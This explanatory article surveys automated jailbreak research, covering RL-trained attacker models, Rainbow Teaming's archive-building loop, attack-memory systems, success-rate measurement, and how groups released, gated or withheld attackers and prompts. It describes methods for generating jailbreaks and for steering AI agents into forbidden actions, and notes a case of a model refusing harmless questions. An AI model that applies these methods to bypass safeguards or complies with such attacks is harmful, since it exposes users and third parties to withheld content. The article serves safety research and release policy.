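# Misuse risk from releasing automated attacker models and jailbreak archives

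## What could be released, and why is it disputed?

Companies that offer chatbots train the underlying language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write and converse) to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Safety researchers test this training by attacking the models, and since 2022 they have increasingly used other programs to do so. Some of these programs are language models trained to write attacks. Others are search programs that repeatedly vary a prompt, the text a user sends to a model, and save the versions that work. Such a project produces an attacker, its code and a collection of prompts, and the researchers must decide which of these to publish. All of them can be useful both to people who repair models and to people who want to abuse them.

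### Refusals, jailbreaks and red teaming

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many also add separate filters that screen the user's question or the model's answer. Neither safeguard is fully reliable. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may decline a question once and answer it on another try, and a filter catches only what its makers taught it to recognise.

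A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Researchers call a jailbreak universal when it works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) distinguish the harm a person seeks from the way they ask for it, because one way of asking can serve many harms. Their group, part of the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, gave eight models harmful requests, first plainly and then reworded with eleven known attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models may have recognised the attack or failed to understand the reworded request, or their answers may have been judged incorrectly.

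Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its faults before others do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. In AI, the red team acts as a hostile user, and the developer can use the failures the team finds to retrain the model or adjust the filters.

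### From hand-written to automated attacks

The AI company Anthropic ran one of the largest early exercises in attacking a model by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a scoring model, which it then used to train safer assistants.

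The project collected 38,961 attacks but showed the limits of writing them by hand. The workers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers, whose pay depended on how many conversations they finished, filled in the same template repeatedly. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

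Earlier the same year, researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind had tried the alternative. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model writes test questions, the target model (the model under attack) answers them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text picks out the bad answers. With no special training, the attacker model wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from a large chatbot. The group then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply. The most aggressive version succeeded with more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues later built an open-ended attack generator, a program that searches for varied as well as successful prompts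 and produces an archive of them.

The usual reasons for automating attacks are still to save labor and find more weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that manual testing takes skilled staff, planning and time, and that human testers overlook some weaknesses. Automated attacks may also succeed more often. In the data behind *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), from a set of AI hacking challenges called Crucible, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. However, only 3 to 5% of users automated anything, and they may well have been more skilled, so automation probably does not explain the whole gap.

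Perez and colleagues already saw that outsiders could attack commercial models in the same automated way. They noted that an outsider needs only one successful attack, while the defender has to guard against every possible one. They also noted that the developer has some advantages, since it can test before launch, ask unlimited questions, and see the model's internals and training data.

### What an attack success rate measures

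Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as having produced the forbidden content. The judge can be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies instead count requests, and score a request as a success if any attempt at it succeeded.

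The same attack can have very different success rates depending on how many tries it gets and how the answers are judged. Suppose a tester has 20 forbidden requests and an attack that works one time in ten on each. With one try per request, the tester can expect about two successes, a rate of 10%. With ten tries per request, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, so the tester can expect about 13 successes. Now suppose the judge was a phrase list that accepts any answer without an apology, and a person who reads the 13 successful answers finds that six are gibberish. The rate falls to 7 in 20, or 35%.

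Real studies have found differences at least as large. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the answers with three judges. One type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a judge model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers merely returned the request. Human judges also disagree. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 of their attacks again, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 after they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

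An attack's measured success rate rises with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore scores about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 tries from a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for its rival. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the rival had one.

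They also sent each of 160 requests to a small model 50 times without a jailbreak, and the judge accepted at least one answer for 83% of the requests. The model's word choice was set to be unusually random, and some of the requests were hardly harmful. Still, the result shows how much of a high success rate can come from repeated attempts.

Finally, the rate depends on the target. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four companies' leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts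 assembled the jailbreaks by hand.

A judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. For example, attacks might succeed exactly half the time against each of two models. If the judge catches 90% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the difference in its errors. Chouldechova and colleagues use such a case to argue that studies should report a judge's errors separately for each target model.

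### The layers of a release

An artifact is anything a study could publish besides its text, such as code, model weights, prompts or logs. The table arranges the text and artifacts of a jailbreak study in layers, from the least to the most directly usable.

| Layer | What it holds | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Which models gave way, and how often | Compare models, press a developer for repairs, or pick the weakest target |
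| The description of the method | An account in words of how the attack works | Rebuild the attack, given programming skill and time |
| The code | The program that carries out the attack | Run or modify the attack against any model within reach, given computing power |
| The trained attacker's weights | The numerical parameters of the attacker model after training | Generate new prompts without paying for the training, or train the attacker further |
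| The successful prompts | A jailbreak archive: stored prompts that have worked on one or more targets | Paste a prompt into a chat window with no technical skill, or train a defence on it |
| The target's harmful answers | The text that the target should have withheld | Use the content without any model, or check whether the judge was right |

Even a finding published on its own may help an attacker. Timm and colleagues observe that a malicious user blocked by one model could look for another that will help, and a ranking of models shortens that search.

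The table orders the layers by the skill a reader needs, not by how long each stays useful. Providers patch widely circulated prompts, so Timm and colleagues expected verbatim copies to work less well and adapted the underlying mechanisms to new wording instead. Their 67 building blocks, most from public sources, allow more than 100 million combinations. A description of a method may therefore stay useful longer than an archive of prompts it produced. Some researchers nevertheless publish descriptions of methods but withhold the prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), for example, names the general kinds of framing that worked but omits the exact wording, on the ground that it could help abusers without a matching benefit to research.

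Releasing one layer can also help attackers build another. Perez and colleagues noted that even if old prompts fail on a new model, an attacker can use them as training data instead of starting from nothing. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that someone could train a deliberately harmful model on their transcripts, which include harmful answers.

But outsiders need the last two layers to check a study. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that stores the prompts, the answers, the judge's verdicts and the attack's settings for each entry. Another group can score those answers again with a better judge, but without them it has to repeat the experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues had to do so because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

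### Served and open-weight models

The effect of a published attack depends on who controls the target model. A served model runs on a company's own machines, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the company can change it for everybody at once. When a jailbreak becomes public, the company can retrain the model, add a filter, limit the number of questions per account or close an account.

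An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its maker can publish a corrected version but cannot recall or patch the copies people already hold, so a jailbreak prompt that works on the old version keeps working wherever someone still runs that version without extra protection. A firm that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own filters, but these protect only that firm's service. According to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, nobody can contain such models after release, and others can retrain them to get past the built-in safeguards. Someone with the skill to do that does not need a jailbreak, so a published prompt matters less to that person than to a user who can only write prompts.

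Attackers can also use open-weight models to prepare attacks on served ones. They can practise on a downloaded model with no account to lose and no limit on questions, then try the results on a served model. Researchers call it transfer when an attack works on a model other than the one it was developed against. Open-weight models are close enough to the best served ones to make useful practice targets. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind.

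An attacker model is itself a language model, so publishing its weights makes it an open-weight model that its makers cannot withdraw if someone misuses it. Nobody can withdraw prompts or code either once people have copied them, so Maple and colleagues treated each of their decisions to publish as irreversible.

### The dispute

Supporters of release argue that researchers find and fix failures faster when everyone can study them. Ganguli and colleagues gave this reason for publishing their attacks, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds that developers can train models on successful prompts to resist later ones. Supporters of limits argue that exact prompts, reusable templates and working code make misuse easier, and that this material most helps people who could not have produced it themselves. Maple and colleagues add that developers can train a model against a published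 test so that it scores well without becoming safer. They would publish methods and overall results, and show the rest to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

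## How do trained attackers and open-ended generators produce attacks?

Most automated attacks run in a loop, where the judge's score for one answer influences the next prompt. The two main types of attack program differ in how they store what has worked. A trained attacker is a language model whose parameters change during the attack, making it more likely to write the kinds of prompt that succeeded. An open-ended attack generator usually leaves its language models unchanged, keeps successful prompts in an archive and builds new prompts from them.

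### How a reward trains an attacker

Researchers usually train attackers by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual training goal as making the average of this quantity as large as possible:

*R*(*y*) − *β* · *D*(*π*, *π*<sub>ref</sub>)

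Here *y* is the target's answer, and *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for how harmful that answer is. *D* measures how far the attacker model *π* is from an ordinary language model *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and *β* sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the attacker could end up producing gibberish that happens to score well.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe how the score changes the attacker in two recent systems, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both systems train attackers for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads on a user's behalf. The attacker writes a group of candidate attacks for the same goal, and each candidate receives a score *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training rule then computes

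*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the group's mean score and *σ* its standard deviation. Candidates with a positive *A* become more likely, and those with a negative *A* less likely.

If the attacker writes eight candidates and one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success receives about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The next group will probably contain more candidates like the successful one. Once all eight succeed with the same trick, every score equals the mean, and the rule doesn't push the attacker to try anything else.

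Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. Hong and colleagues suggest that it happens because training reinforces the few prompts that already work and the formula gives no credit for writing new ones. In an early example, most of the questions written by Perez and colleagues' attacker came to share one word. With a heavier penalty for drifting, that attacker's questions were about as varied as those of paid human testers and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. But the penalty also holds back the search for effective prompts, and Hong and colleagues found no setting that gave both high success and high variety.

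### Novelty bonuses

Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for novelty, borrowing an idea known in reinforcement learning as curiosity. Their program keeps a record of every prompt the attacker has written and compares each new prompt with that record, once by shared word sequences and once by meaning. For meaning, the bonus is

*B*(*x*) = − Σ cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′))

where the sum runs over all earlier prompts *x*′. The function *φ* turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine is close to 1 when two sentences mean nearly the same thing. The bonus therefore shrinks with repetition. For example, suppose a prompt always earns the top harm score of 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0.01. Each identical copy in the record takes 0.01 off the reward, so after 100 copies the prompt earns nothing.

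The group tested the idea with an attacker based on GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. When the target had to continue movie reviews, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic answers as the ordinary one, but with much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic answers. Making the attacker's word choice more random did not produce the same variety, which suggests that much of the variety came from the record of earlier prompts.

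The curious attacker also found 196 prompts that a classifier scored as drawing toxic replies from Llama 2-chat 7B, which Meta had trained to avoid such replies. In one printed example, the model politely denied that college football is a real activity, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51%. Another reply, which told the user that a language model cannot become a doctor, scored 94%. Both replies are wrong but hardly harmful, so the result is weaker than it looks, and the attacker seems to have found faults in the classifier as well as in the target.

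Later work changed what the attacker is rewarded for. *DiveR-CT* (2024) argues that searching for the most toxic answer may not meet all of a defender's needs, and it uses constrained training to balance harmfulness against variety. In *RedRFT* (2025), Zheng, Ma and colleagues rebuilt five reward-trained attackers on the same training code. They found that the constrained approach outperformed the original curiosity method, and that a bonus for each new word worked about as well as a bonus for the whole prompt. They considered earlier comparisons unreliable, partly because those comparisons counted gibberish and partly because they measured novelty while the record of prompts was still growing.

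*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits generating attacks into two steps. A language model first lists many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, and the attacker then learns to achieve them. The attacker still settled on a small set of tactics, so the researchers let it make several attempts in a row, showed it the earlier ones, and rewarded each new attempt for succeeding in a different style.

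Rewarding an attacker for varied wording can still leave it with only a few strategies. He et al. found that RL-Hammer and PISmith earned their variety rewards by rephrasing the same few strategies. They then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to resist the attacks each system had found. PISmith had succeeded more often during training, at 68.75% against 33.39% for RL-Hammer. But the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE instead breaks successful attacks into recurring components and rewards the attacker only for successes that the known components cannot explain. These results come from prompt injection, but the OpenAI group saw a similar narrowing in its own attacker, which it also trained on jailbreaks.

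### Quality-diversity search

Open-ended generators use quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind rather than the best solution overall. Each candidate *x* has a fitness *f*(*x*), which measures how good it is, and a descriptor *d*(*x*), which records what kind it is. For each descriptor *z*, the search tries to find the fittest *x* with *d*(*x*) = *z*.

The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites. It divides the space of descriptors into a grid and stores at most one solution per cell. In each round, the program picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly to make *x*′, and computes its fitness *f*(*x*′) and its cell *z*′ = *d*(*x*′). With *G* for the grid of solutions and *F* for the grid of their fitness scores, the rule is:

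if *G*[*z*′] is empty or *f*(*x*′) > *F*[*z*′], then *G*[*z*′] ← *x*′ and *F*[*z*′] ← *f*(*x*′)

Suppose one cell holds a solution with a fitness of 0.9 and a neighbouring cell is empty. The program discards a new solution with a fitness of 0.3 if it belongs in the occupied cell, but keeps it if it belongs in the empty one. A search that kept only the highest-scoring solutions would discard it in both cases. Once kept, the weak solution can become the starting point for a better one, in its own cell or another.

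### Rainbow Teaming step by step

Samvelyan and colleagues applied this idea to jailbreaks in 2024. Their main grid has 10 risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and 10 attack styles, such as role play or slang, which makes 100 cells. A language model first writes some starting prompts. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one stored prompt, the parent, at random from the archive.
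2. It chooses the cell that the new prompt should fill, favouring cells whose current prompts score poorly.
3. A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new attack style.
4. The program discards the result if it is too similar to its parent. In the main experiments this removed about 24% of the rewritten prompts.
5. The target model answers the new prompt.
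6. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and picks the more harmful. It ignores the prompts themselves. It makes the comparison several times with the order swapped, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.
7. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the cell's occupant. An empty cell accepts the new prompt without a comparison.

The procedure differs from MAP-Elites in two ways. It chooses the cell before writing the prompt, so it needs no classifier to sort prompts afterwards, and the mutator cannot skip whole categories. It also uses the judge's comparison instead of a fitness score to decide what to keep.

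The comparison solved a problem with an early version that used a scoring model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the team's account of how the scorer began to label safe answers as unsafe and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. In a later test, a version that relied on scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, did better than the standard version when Llama Guard measured the result, but worse when GPT-4 did. The Llama Guard version's archive also almost stopped changing once the prompts reached the maximum score. A comparison has no maximum, so the search can always look for a less safe answer.

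After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 prompts in each archive worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These were small models, and even the newer Llama dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The rates also cover only the prompts that were kept. Each round tried at least 16 prompts, so a run tried tens of thousands to fill the 100 places in the archive, and the share of all attempts that worked may have been much lower.

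The judges were reasonably reliable. Four of the researchers rated 100 answers by hand and found 70% unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. The system prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of judge. An older prompt that stressed safety cut the attack success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%, though it also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

The full method reached a higher success rate than two simplified versions, one that ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and one that rewrote each prompt only within its own cell. These comparisons show that it helps to build on earlier prompts and to carry them from one category to another. The idea is that a prompt that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. The team repeated the comparison with the from-scratch version in a separate search for trivia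 questions that a model answers wrongly. The full method filled 97% of the cells with an average fitness of 0.91, while the from-scratch version filled 90% with an average of 0.79.

Removing the similarity check raised the success rate to 99% but made the prompts much more alike. A grid does not guarantee variety, because the search can copy its best prompts into many cells, as it did here. Something similar happens to reward-trained attackers.

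The grid also limits what the search can find, since researchers must choose its categories in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by grouping prompts into "species" based on how compatible their texts are. A search that spreads its effort widely is less suited to a specific request. When Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to write 1,000 prompts for 100 specified harms, only 8 prompts succeeded according to one classifier, covering 7 of the harms, and 66 succeeded according to Llama Guard, covering 41. Both counts were still higher than those of a rival method that used the same mutator.

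### Larger archives and attack memory

Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, let each cell hold many prompts. A judge model gives every new prompt a fitness *f*(*x*′), its estimate of the probability that the target's answer is unsafe, and the program keeps every prompt above a threshold *η*, which the researchers set at 0.6:

*G*[*z*′] ← *G*[*z*′] ∪ {*x*′ : *f*(*x*′) > *η*}

New prompts never replace old ones, so the archive only grows. It averaged 10,418 prompts against Ministral-8B, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. On one set of starting questions, 87.39% of the stored prompts worked. The paper's headline figure of 95.55% covers only the best prompt in each cell. Rainbow Teaming scored 54.36% in the same test, but it ran for 1,000 rounds instead of the original 2,000 and apparently used a much smaller mutator, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.

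RainbowPlus also uses numerical scores again, which had proved unreliable in Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues checked their results with a larger judge, but it came from the same Llama Guard family as the one that guided the search, so the two may share some errors. On a separate test of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on 79% to 98% against ten small open-weight models, 29% against GPT-4o Mini and 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano, the last two being models served by OpenAI. A request counted as a success if any of the prompts derived from it worked.

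Other systems store ways of attacking instead of finished prompts. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) records how often each combination of attacks has succeeded and uses that record to choose the next one. A second program searches recent research papers for new attacks, turns promising ones into code, and adds those that pass a test, so a published description can become a working attack without a human programmer. On a standard set of harmful requests, *AutoRedTeamer* succeeded 82% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B and 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rainbow Teaming succeeded 18% and 0% of the time, but it made only 4 model calls per request at that stage, while *AutoRedTeamer* made 14 against Llama and 12 against Claude.

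*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoAttack, a program that records how well each of its stored techniques works. It can reuse a technique, adapt it or invent a new one. The program puts new techniques through a trial period, retires any that stop working, and occasionally tries retired ones again. It chooses techniques based on their past success and how uncertain their success rates are. A technique that has worked in 60 of 100 attempts is usually a safer choice than one that has worked in 1 of 2, but the program sometimes picks the second because its true success rate could be higher.

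With up to 80 attempts allowed per request, MemoAttack succeeded on 93% to 97% of 150 harmful requests against each of Kimi-k2.5, MiniMax-M2.1 and Qwen3.5. That was 10 to 12 percentage points more than the best rival. Over a sequence of 400 requests against Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per request, measured over the latest 50 requests, fell from 19.74 to 10.92, apparently because MemoAttack used experience from earlier requests.

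### Fixed lists and reusable programs

A trained attacker or a generator can be run again on a new target, including one that did not exist when the researchers built it, while an archive stays the same after a developer has trained a model to refuse its prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a model on prompts that Rainbow Teaming had found, then ran the method on it again and still found new prompts that worked, though fewer.

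*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tests successive versions of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. It evolves an archive of attacks on a grid of 252 cells and also replays stored attacks to see whether they transfer between versions. Unlike replay, a new search can also find weaknesses that the older model did not have.

Rerunning an attack program takes more resources than copying a list of prompts. A generator needs access to the target, a mutator, a judge and enough computing power for thousands of rounds. A trained attacker can write prompts for a new target immediately, but its parameters reflect what worked on the old one, so it may need further training. People can copy an attack memory as easily as an archive, but its entries are techniques that a program can apply to new requests, so blocking the prompts already seen may not block the next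 ones.

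## What have researchers released, gated or withheld?

Most research groups publish only part of what they have made. They usually describe their method well enough for others to rebuild it, then decide separately whether to release the code, the attacker model's weights and the prompts that worked. They most often hold back the prompts, especially those that worked on commercial models. In two studies from 2026, researchers withheld the prompts but published the attacker models that had written them. Those who publish usually argue that similar attacks already circulate, so one more adds little, while those who withhold usually argue that anyone can misuse a working prompt immediately.

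### Full release

Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks that its crowdworkers had written, and Ganguli and colleagues listed the arguments they had weighed for and against the release. They hoped it would encourage other organisations to share what they learn from red teaming, and they expected researchers to use the data to train filters, study automated attacks and map how models fail. The earlier Bot Adversarial Dialogues dataset, about a tenth of the size, had already proved useful. The team regarded the release as a public good because few outsiders could have paid to collect a dataset this large.

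Anthropic's researchers also listed risks of releasing the data. Someone could train a harmful model on it, readers would come across offensive material, and the conversations might reveal unknown weaknesses in systems already in use. The automatic filter could miss some personal information. People could also pick out the worst examples to give Anthropic bad publicity.

In June 2022 an independent researcher trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from a message board with a long reputation for racist and sexist content, and later deployed it. Ganguli and colleagues took this as evidence that one person could fairly easily build a harmful model from public data. The example also weakens the case against releasing Anthropic's data, because the researcher didn't need it.

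Before deciding, Ganguli and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that were running language models, most of whom favoured release. They concluded that the benefit to research outweighed the potential harm, but they regretted having decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. They also could not fully measure the harm. Some workers had asked the models for instructions on making explosives or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers.

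A year later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) released an automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program uses the parameters of open-weight models to search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the results can also work on models whose parameters are secret. They disclosed the research in full because the technique was easy to implement, similar ones had appeared before, and any dedicated team would eventually find it. They judged the additional harm to be small "for the time being" because people were already sharing hand-written jailbreaks widely, but they expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

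Before publishing, the researchers warned the companies whose closed models they had attacked, and they expected the paper's examples to stop working as a result. They did not know whether or how developers could fix the underlying weakness. The warning therefore protected commercial services against particular strings of text, but the program for finding new ones became public.

That program is now easy to run. HarmBench, a public testing framework that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, supplies default settings for it and several other attacks. *JailbreakBench* (2024) is just as open, with all its code and data under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse.

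Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used HarmBench's settings to run six attacks against several defences. They left out Crescendo, which resembles their own approach more closely than those six do, because its code was not yet public.

### Filters and conditions

Some groups publish a collection of prompts but remove part of it, or ask readers to meet a condition first. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) planned to set a condition for access to WildJailbreak, the dataset they describe in *WildTeaming at Scale*. Their program collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. Language models then combined these tactics into new prompts. Besides jailbreaks, the dataset's examples, about 262,000 in total, include direct requests for harmful things and harmless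 requests that resemble harmful ones. Developers can use the harmless ones to train models not to refuse too readily.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the data could elicit harmful answers from models. They planned to place it behind a content warning and an agreement limiting its use to researchers with a valid reason for needing it. They believed that the benefit of faster safety research far outweighed the marginal risk. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) includes the dataset among those it uses and describes it as open-source.

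Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, removed material instead of restricting who could read it. They had asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of a small language model through an ordinary chat window, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt. The testers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of 240 harmful requests, depending on the defence. The group also ran six automated attacks against three of the defences. Combined, these attacks succeeded on 8.3% to 68.3% of the requests.

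The researchers built a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks from the successful conversations, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Each entry also records the tester's main tactic, the time taken and the tester's notes on why the conversation went as it did. These notes may interest an attacker as much as the prompts, since they explain how an experienced person adapts to a refusal.

Before release, the group deleted all the models' answers and many of the conversations about biological, chemical and computer security. The biological material was a particular concern because, in a separate experiment, the testers had recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions by attacking a model whose developers had tried to make it forget dangerous biological knowledge. Lawyers helped the group check that the remaining data complied with US export controls, which restrict the sharing of certain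 military and dual-use technology. The group also got permission to attack the one commercial model in the study, and told the developers of all four defences about the results before releasing the data.

Deleting the answers keeps the dataset from serving as a ready-made manual, but three of the four defended models are public, so a reader could run the remaining prompts against them and probably get similar answers. Li and colleagues judged that the marginal risk of releasing these prompts was low, citing Zou and colleagues' earlier reasoning and noting that many other collections of hand-written jailbreaks, such as *WildTeaming at Scale*, were already widely available. The WildTeaming researchers had planned to restrict access to their data, but within months Li and colleagues were citing its existence as a reason to release another collection.

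Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) promised in *AutoRed* to open-source their datasets, by which they meant that people could apply for access. Their attacker model writes each prompt from the viewpoint of an invented person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist. A second model scores each prompt from 0 to 6 by predicting how many of six small target models it would defeat. The group kept 820 prompts that scored 6 and 6,342 that scored 5. Those that scored 6 succeeded against all eight larger models in the main test, at rates from 43.54% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83.78% on a DeepSeek model.

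Diao and colleagues worried that people might use attack prompts maliciously, so they planned to review each application for access and approve only research that would improve safety. But their paper prints the instructions they gave the attacker model, and others can obtain that model. A reader could therefore generate similar prompts without applying.

That reader would still have to find the effective prompts. Of the 100,000 prompts the group produced with its method, only 373 received one of the two highest scores. The application process mainly restricts access to the results of this sorting, which took a trained scoring model and tens of thousands of test attacks to set up.

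It is also unclear how dangerous the prompts are. One printed example from the larger set asks about home remedies for a dog's infection, and the reply recommends seeing a vet. The group's judge agreed fairly well with human reviewers overall, but examples like this suggest that some of the restricted prompts would be of little use to a malicious user.

### Public methods, private prompts

Some researchers publish the method but withhold the successful prompts. Scale AI did this in 2025 with J2, short for "jailbreaking to jailbreak". A person first jailbreaks a commercial model so that it is willing to attack other models or another copy of itself. The model then improves by studying its earlier failures. As attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against GPT-4o on HarmBench's requests 93.0% and 91.0% of the time, respectively.

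Scale described this process publicly but withheld the prompts that turn a model into an attacker, and it released only selected parts of the conversations. The J2 attacker is a commercial model plus those prompts, so withholding them comes close to withholding the attacker. Anyone who wants to use the method must first find a way to jailbreak a capable model, after which the method makes the remaining steps easier.

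Scale's ethics statement repeats Zou and colleagues' case for full disclosure almost word for word, including the claim that any dedicated team would discover the technique. It then makes an exception for the prompts, giving priority to preventing misuse because it is so easy to convert a model into an attacker. These two arguments are in tension, because secrecy does little to stop a team that can find the prompts itself, though it can still stop people who would only have copied them. The statement also omits Zou and colleagues' remark that the extra harm was small only for the time being.

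In *ADVERSA*, the independent researcher Harry Owiredu-Ashley published an attacker model but withheld the prompts that succeeded. The attacker is Llama 3.1 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, trained further for about ten hours on a single graphics processor. Owiredu-Ashley built it because ordinary models often refuse to write attacks. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 declined about 85% of such requests. Much of the training data came from earlier public collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a list from Zou and colleagues' study.

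The attacker held 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three commercial models. It succeeded in four, two with Claude Opus 4.6 and one each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley released the attacker, the code, the conversation logs and the judges' reasoning, but withheld the prompts that had worked and the descriptions of two of the goals. Researchers can request the withheld material. Owiredu-Ashley did not warn the companies, reasoning that the successful types of framing were already well known.

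Withholding four successful prompts offers limited protection when other people can run the model that wrote them. Three of the four successes came with the attacker's opening message, so a user might not need many attempts to find more, though 15 conversations are too few to estimate a rate. Equipment is a bigger obstacle, because Owiredu-Ashley ran the attacker on four data-centre processors, while someone with a copied prompt needs only a chat window. Withholding the prompts makes most sense as a barrier to casual users, and it does much less to stop anyone who can rent such machines.

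In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) based their release decision on the target. They trained a small open-weight model, Slingshot, to persuade an AI agent that controls someone's email, bank account or other services to do something it should refuse. Slingshot cannot use these services itself. The test environment records whether the agent carried out the forbidden action, so the success rate does not depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

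Slingshot's training used 156 hours of processor time and no examples of successful attacks. On 41 difficult tasks that were not part of the training, it succeeded in 67.0% of attempts against the agent model it had trained against, compared with 1.7% before training. Its success rate against other agents was 56.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3% for GPT-5 Nano and zero for Claude 3 Haiku.

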